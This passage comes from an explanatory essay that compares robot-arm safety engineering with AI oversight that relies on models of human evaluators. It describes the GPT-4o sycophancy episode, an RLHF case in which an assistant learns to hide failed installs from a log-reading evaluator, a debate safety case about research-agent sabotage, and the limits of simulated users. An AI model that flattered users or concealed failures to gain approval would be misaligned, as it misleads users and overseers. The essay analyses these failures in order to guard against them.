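5. Testers check the requirements on data that the developers did not use.
6. The developer integrates the predictor and checks that the assumptions hold in the working system.

AMLAS requires the developer to state which workers the claim covers before testing it, so data from a single test person could not count as complete for a factory with hundreds of workers. But the method takes the safety requirements for the whole machine as given, and the developer must still justify the thresholds. A developer could sensibly use AMLAS to build the claim before sale and indicators in the style of UL 4600 to check it afterwards.

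### A conventional channel around the learned part

The company could avoid most of these difficulties by adding a conventional safety scanner that stops the arm based on the fixed human speed. The predictor could then slow the arm earlier or steer it away from a worker, but it could not override the scanner's stop. Engineers can test the scanner using established standards, and a wrong forecast would waste only production time.

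This design may also change the predictor's legal status. The European Union explains that AI intended solely for purposes such as optimising performance has no safety function under the AI Act. The predictor would also have to be harmless when it fails, which the scanner is meant to ensure.

Letting the scanner override the predictor gives up much of the extra production that the predictor was meant to provide. The predictor can still help somewhat, because an arm that anticipates where a worker is going can take another path and trigger the scanner less often. If the scanner caused 40 stops an hour at six seconds each, avoiding half of them would save two minutes an hour, which may not be enough to pay for the cameras.

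A compromise is to let the scanner cover slow approaches and leave fast ones to the predictor. In the earlier example of an arm moving at 1 m/s, everything except the person's own movement took up 45 centimetres of the separation distance, and the arm needed 0.4 seconds to stop. The scanner's stopping distance then determines how much it can cover alone:

| Distance at which the scanner stops the arm | Fastest approach the scanner covers alone |
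|---|---|
| 1.09 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 0.85 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.70 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.45 m | None |

If the scanner caught 99 out of every 100 dangerous forecast errors, the predictor could make one such error every 10,000 hours and the arm would still meet a target of one per million hours. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need 30,000 hours without a dangerous error instead of three million. Ten arms running non-stop would log that in about four months.

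But the 99% figure also depends on how people behave. If forecasts fail mainly when workers lunge, a scanner set for slow approaches will catch few of those failures. The developer could start with the scanner set at 1.09 metres and record how fast workers are moving whenever a forecast fails. Once it had enough records, it could apply to shorten the distance.

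## AI oversight that depends on a model of the human overseer

A camera unit beside a robot arm has to forecast where workers will be. Developers of chatbots and other AI systems also make assumptions about people when they train a system on what people approve of and count on reviewers to notice and stop bad behaviour. If people don't judge, respond or intervene as assumed, the system can learn the wrong goal or pass a test it should have failed.

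### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

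OpenAI had this evidence before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but the sessions did not explicitly flag sycophancy |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

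OpenAI had to weigh a vague unease against measured approval. It went with the approval, and later said this was the wrong call.

The thumbs-up signal used in training and the A/B test both relied on the assumption that people approve of answers that are good for them. The test could therefore miss errors that this assumption had introduced in training, just as a second camera feeding the same predictor would miss the same lunge. The expert testers provided a different check because they compared the model's behavior with a written description of how it should behave.

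### Inferring a goal from people's choices

Training on approval is a form of *reward learning*, in which a program infers what people want from what they choose. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), evaluators compare two pieces of work, A and B, and the program usually assumes that they choose according to this rule:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

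Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter used the same kind of rule to predict where a person would walk. Here the program runs it backwards. If p is the share of evaluators who prefer A, then

value of A − value of B = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ β

With β set to 1, a 73% preference for A means A is worth one point more than B, and an 88% preference means two points. The program never observes these values directly, so any error in the rule becomes an error in the goal.

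If evaluators are less consistent than the program assumes, but equally so on every question, the error is harmless because all the inferred values shrink in proportion and stay in the same order. Errors that differ between questions can change the order. Suppose that closing a security hole is worth three points and a tidier layout one point. Evaluators judge layout with a β of 1 but find security hard to assess, so their β there is only 0.2. They prefer the tidier layout 73% of the time and the safer code only 65% of the time. A program that assumes a β of 1 throughout infers that security is worth 0.6 points and layout 1 point, so a system trained on those values would tidy the layout before closing the security hole.

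Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases and found that assuming the wrong kind of bias harmed inferences about what those people wanted far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further off. A program that assumes she can see both concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the distant one.

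### When the evaluator sees only the log

An evaluator who sees only part of what a system did can reward it for hiding its failures. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a case where an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that runs computations on a graphics card. The evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can install CUDA normally, or it can suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log.

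Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding a failure subtracts a further amount, set here at 1. If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried to install CUDA. She therefore values that log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 points.

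| Outcome | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA both installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows it | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the assistant hides it | −5 | 0.4 |
| The assistant stops after the drivers | 1 | 0.4 |

Suppose the installation works half the time. Running it openly is worth 3.5 points on average, and the evaluator also values it at 3.5. Suppressing the errors is worth only 3 points, but she values it at 5.7, so training on her feedback produces an assistant that hides failures. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. It can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because training rewards what the evaluator believes. With these values, she would score openness higher only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

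Suppose we extend the example so that, after a failed installation, the assistant can make a second, openly logged attempt that works with probability q. Ignoring the points lost on the first attempt, this repair is worth 15q − 4 points on average, which is always better than a hidden failure. But a hidden failure looks worth 0.4 points to the evaluator, so the evaluator's feedback favours hiding over repairing whenever the repair has less than about a 29% chance of working.

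Making evaluators more suspicious can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure values that choice at −4.4 points. An open attempt is worth −2.5, so she rewards the assistant for an attempt that isn't worth making, because it shows that nothing was hidden. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. They prove that if the same events always leave the same log, any suboptimal policy that ordinary RLHF learns must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

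A training program given the evaluator's beliefs can do better than ordinary RLHF. In four tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy every time, and a version given her exact beliefs chose the right one three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. Even then, the program can't learn from any amount of her feedback that she places no value on suppressing errors, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed them.

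### How much accuracy the human model needs

Nobody has an exact model of how people judge, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for programs that infer a goal by watching people perform a task.

Hong and colleagues first prove a discouraging result for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small, there could be a person who behaves within that tolerance of the model but whose goal the program gets badly wrong. But the proof constructs this person by altering her behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

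Their second result needs an assumption called log-concavity. Roughly, as someone comes to value a thing more, an action that has become less attractive to her never becomes attractive again. In that case,

expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

where D measures how far the person's behaviour differs from the model, averaged over the situations she gets into, and c measures how strongly her behaviour depends on her goal. If c is 1 and D is 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, so a typical error is at most about 0.2. Because the bound applies to the squared error, D has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the typical error.

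Hong and colleagues checked this with simulated biases and with recordings of ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A program that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong landing targets, and its error shrank steadily as its model got closer to how they actually played.

This is good evidence that better human models help when people's mistakes don't depend on the program. It is weaker evidence about training on approval, where the system being judged also produces what the evaluator sees. A player misjudges gravity regardless of who is watching, but an assistant can learn which logs an evaluator misreads. This makes the adversarial case that Hong and colleagues set aside more plausible in approval training.

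### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If developers knew what an evaluator thought a system had done, they could interpret her feedback as a judgment of that behavior instead of what the system actually did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea mathematically. Its example comes from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Given that they believed the hand had grasped the ball, a program can infer that they value grasping.

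Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its *features*, such as "the ball is in the hand". The evaluator's score is the sum over features of how strongly she believes each one is present, multiplied by how much she values it:

score = Σ (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

With enough different observations, the program can solve these equations for the values. Suppose an evaluator values both passing tests and correctness, and always believes that code has both or neither. She gives passing code 5 points. The program learns that the two values add up to 5, but it can't determine whether passing is worth 1 and correctness 4, or passing 5 and correctness 0. If it settles on 5 and 0, it will reward code that passes the tests by any means. Developers can find the right values by showing her code that passes the tests but that she knows is wrong. If she gives it 1 point, correctness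 must be worth 4.

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to remove all such ambiguity. Since nobody can list every feature a person thinks in, they also show that a broader model is enough if it is complete and a linear map translates its features into hers in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large language model. The work is theoretical, and they have not shown that such a model captures what real evaluators believe. A developer who used one would have to validate it as carefully as a robot maker validates a predictor.

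### Language models that play the user

Developers also need people when they test *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Recruiting people for every test is slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model play the user. As with simulated road users, the test is less reliable if these simulated users don't react as real people would. Several studies in 2026 compared simulated users with real people.

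*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, all playing the customer with the same agent on the same 165 tasks. The tasks came from τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. As the customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and almost never wrote a short message. Simulators also tended to supply details such as order numbers before the agent asked, so the agent had less chance to fail through misunderstanding.

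The size of the simulator's error depends on which people it simulates. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited several groups of people, most with about 40 members, and had each person attempt four of 18 retail tasks from the same benchmark. They sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated user, then measured how much its success rate with real people differed at each level.

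| Group | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

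The agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English worse than speakers of Standard American English. This difference is statistically significant after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI, but the differences in success between countries are not.

The gaps in the right-hand column are less certain. Most groups had only about 27 conversations at each level, so even a perfect simulator would show an average gap of four or five points by chance. Only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over took part, and for them the gap expected by chance is about six points. Seshadri and colleagues also set the levels from five simulated runs per task. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has a one in three chance of failing all five, which would put it at the 0% level. Some of the gap at the extremes therefore comes from how tasks were assigned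 to levels. Both problems affect every group, so they can't easily explain why one group's gap is much larger than another's.

Volunteers in these studies were playing assigned roles, so someone told to return a parcel wouldn't decide to keep it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen stopped a sample of the conversations at several points, had a language model write the customer's next message, and compared it with the real one. The simulator matched eventual buyers almost exactly. For people who didn't buy, only 13.5% of the simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of the real ones, and the share that weighed up the offer was nearly twice as high. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest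 barely changed the contrast between the two groups, because it then made buyers less interested too.

A test for sycophancy needs users who defend a mistaken view. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined 1,777 real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Whether the assistant was right mattered more. When it endorsed a claim that a language model judged incorrect, real users objected 12% of the time and Luna 58%, often correcting the belief it was supposed to simulate.

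A chatbot tested against Luna would face pressure mainly when it was wrong, so the test would check its facts more than its willingness to disagree with someone. Other simulators did better. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back more than twice as often as real users overall, but the difference between its pushback after challenges and after endorsements was about the same as theirs. Huang's result also depends partly on which language model classified the messages. When one of two alternative models classified them, Luna's difference was also about the same as that of real users.

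Developers can test simulators before relying on them, but existing checks miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten defects into simulated users, such as forgetting a requirement or approving broken work. Three published sets of checks caught six, five and six of them. Simulated users told to accept broken work even received better combined scores. The team's own checks caught all ten, but the team had also designed the defects.

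Simulators can become more lifelike. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), 20 volunteers read conversations and judged whether the customer was human. They identified 80.4% of improved simulated users as human, compared with 80.0% of real people and 46.5% of ordinary simulated users. The volunteers were judging how the messages read, and Chen's simulated customers show that decisions need a separate test. Improving one behaviour can also worsen others. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to correct the differences they had found, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale.

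### Safety filters for conversation

Some researchers want to give conversational AI the kind of protection that the shield gives a robot arm. A *safety filter*, as *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines it in work on AI-assisted racing, continuously monitors a system and changes a proposed action if it could lead to a catastrophic failure later. If g measures how far the current situation is from failure, the filter computes a safety margin V by working backwards from the future:

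V(now) = the smaller of g(now) and [the best action's V(next), assuming the worst human response]

It lets an action through only if the margin stays positive for every response from the person that the human model allows.

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose applying this kind of filter to dialogue. In their example, an assistant is about to tell someone to heat food in a bowl. The person might microwave a metal bowl, so the filter changes the sentence to specify a microwave-safe one. To do this, the filter has to predict what the person will do after reading each version. It also has to recognise a danger that nobody listed in advance, and work with the AI model's internal representation of the conversation, since there are no positions and speeds to measure.

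AI oversight also requires a choice between a wide and a narrow human model. If the model allows only sensible readings of the instruction, the corrected sentence passes. If it also allows people who ignore the instruction, no wording passes, and the assistant can't discuss microwaves at all. A robot designer can settle this with a speed limit, but nobody has an equivalent figure for how badly a reader may misunderstand a sentence.

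A later experiment, *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), applied control-theoretic filters to language-model agents in simulated driving and online shopping. The filters steered agents away from outcomes such as collisions and bankruptcy by replacing risky actions with safer ones, whereas an ordinary guardrail would only block them. In these tasks a program can measure how close the agent is to failure, which helps the mathematics work. The experiment doesn't show whether a filter can protect someone when a conversation puts their beliefs at risk.

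### Judges in a debate

*Debate* is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, each trying to expose flaws in the other's case. A judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. The hope is that a person can judge one disputed step even when she couldn't judge the whole answer.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its company's work. The argument makes four claims: the agent has become good at debating, being good at debating means it is mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The paper presents this argument as a sketch that depends on unsolved research problems.

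The second claim contains most of the human model. Training an agent to win debates makes it honest only if judges favour the honest side, and a high average success rate isn't enough. Suppose judges pick the honest side in 90% of debates overall, but a plausible falsehood wins 70% of the time on one kind of question that makes up 5% of the total. An agent that learns to win will be honest on the other 95% of questions and dishonest on these. The fourth claim then has to cover a systematic error that the agent can repeat whenever this kind of question comes up, which is much harder to tolerate than an occasional random mistake.

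A certifier could test this by staging debates on questions whose answers the organisers know but the judges don't, and reporting the results by type of question. Those results would apply directly only to questions that somebody can already answer. Because developers want to use debate on questions that nobody can answer, they would need a separate argument that judges make the same kinds of mistakes on those questions.

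### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

The maximum speed of a worker's hand limits how far it can move in a given time, even when the prediction is wrong. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how much one message can change an overseer's belief. By Bayes' rule, an overseer who is 1% sure that a program works should become 99% sure after seeing evidence that is 9,801 times more likely if the program works than if it doesn't. A convincing but false test report could seem that strong. A certifier therefore has no known bound to rely on when the forecast of the overseer's judgement is wrong.

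The safe state is also less dependable for an AI system than for a robot. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable, and a chatbot that declines to answer can harm someone who has asked for help in an emergency. The closest equivalent to a robot's stop is returning to the previous version, which took OpenAI days. OpenAI finished releasing its April update to GPT‑4o on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday started a full rollback that took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

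The most serious difference is that training favors answers the evaluator overrates, and her errors on the selected answers grow as training selects more strongly for her approval. Suppose the true quality of a system's possible answers has a standard deviation of one point, and the evaluator's errors have the same standard deviation and average zero. Her score for a randomly chosen answer is right on average. If training selects the highest-scoring answer out of 100, its score will be about 3.5 points above average, and half of that excess will be her error. Out of 10,000 answers, the highest score will be about 5.4 points above average, including 2.7 points of error.

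A robot's planner can do something similar. If it always chooses the fastest movement that the shield approves, it will favour moments when the predicted region is too small more often than chance would suggest. But the worker's speed limits how much harm that can do, and most designers don't train the arm on the predictor's mistakes. Training on approval does this by design, so the machine can adapt during training in ways that make a previously accurate human model inaccurate, much as behavioural adaptation by people can.

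### Slower checks by more people

A major advantage of AI oversight over a robot's stop function is that it allows more time. A robot arm has a fraction of a second to detect that a worker is in danger, whereas a reviewer can often spend an afternoon on a piece of code, run it herself, read the full record and ask a colleague. Developers can also repeat a check before each release, but a robot can't repeat its check once a worker's hand is under a press.

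In the installation example, occasional full inspections would remove the incentive to hide failures. Suppose a second reviewer sees everything in a fraction a of the runs and scores a hidden failure at its true value of −5, while the first evaluator scores the rest at 0.4. Hiding a failure stops paying when

0.4 × (1 − a) − 5a < −4

This requires inspecting more than 81% of runs. If the second reviewer scores a hidden failure at −100 instead, inspecting one run in 20 is enough. A few thorough checks can therefore support many superficial ones, if the penalty is heavy and the reviewer recognises when a failure has been hidden.

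Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If five people each independently judge a case correctly 70% of the time, a majority of them will be right 84% of the time. But if a question misleads each of them 70% of the time, the majority will be wrong 84% of the time. OpenAI's April update pleased many users, and asking more users would only have confirmed that. Other kinds of evidence would have been more useful, and OpenAI has since said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

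Reviewers can grow complacent, like the operator in Tempe, so developers also need to measure reviewers' attention by planting failures among the ordinary cases. If a team catches all of 300 planted failures, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of failures like those. Each new version of the system may produce failures that are harder to spot, so developers would have to repeat the test with new planted failures.

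Reviewers have time to do all this for a software release, but not for everything an AI agent does. If a system carries out a million tasks a day and reviewers spend five minutes on one in 20 of them, the company needs more than 500 people reviewing full time. Many companies will give the job to another language model or an automatic check, which they then have to validate too. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that when the automatic check on τ-bench failed a conversation, people considered it a success 70.6% of the time, and when the check passed one, people considered it a failure or only a partial success a third of the time. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations and gave the agent much higher ratings for being humanlike than the people who had talked to it did.
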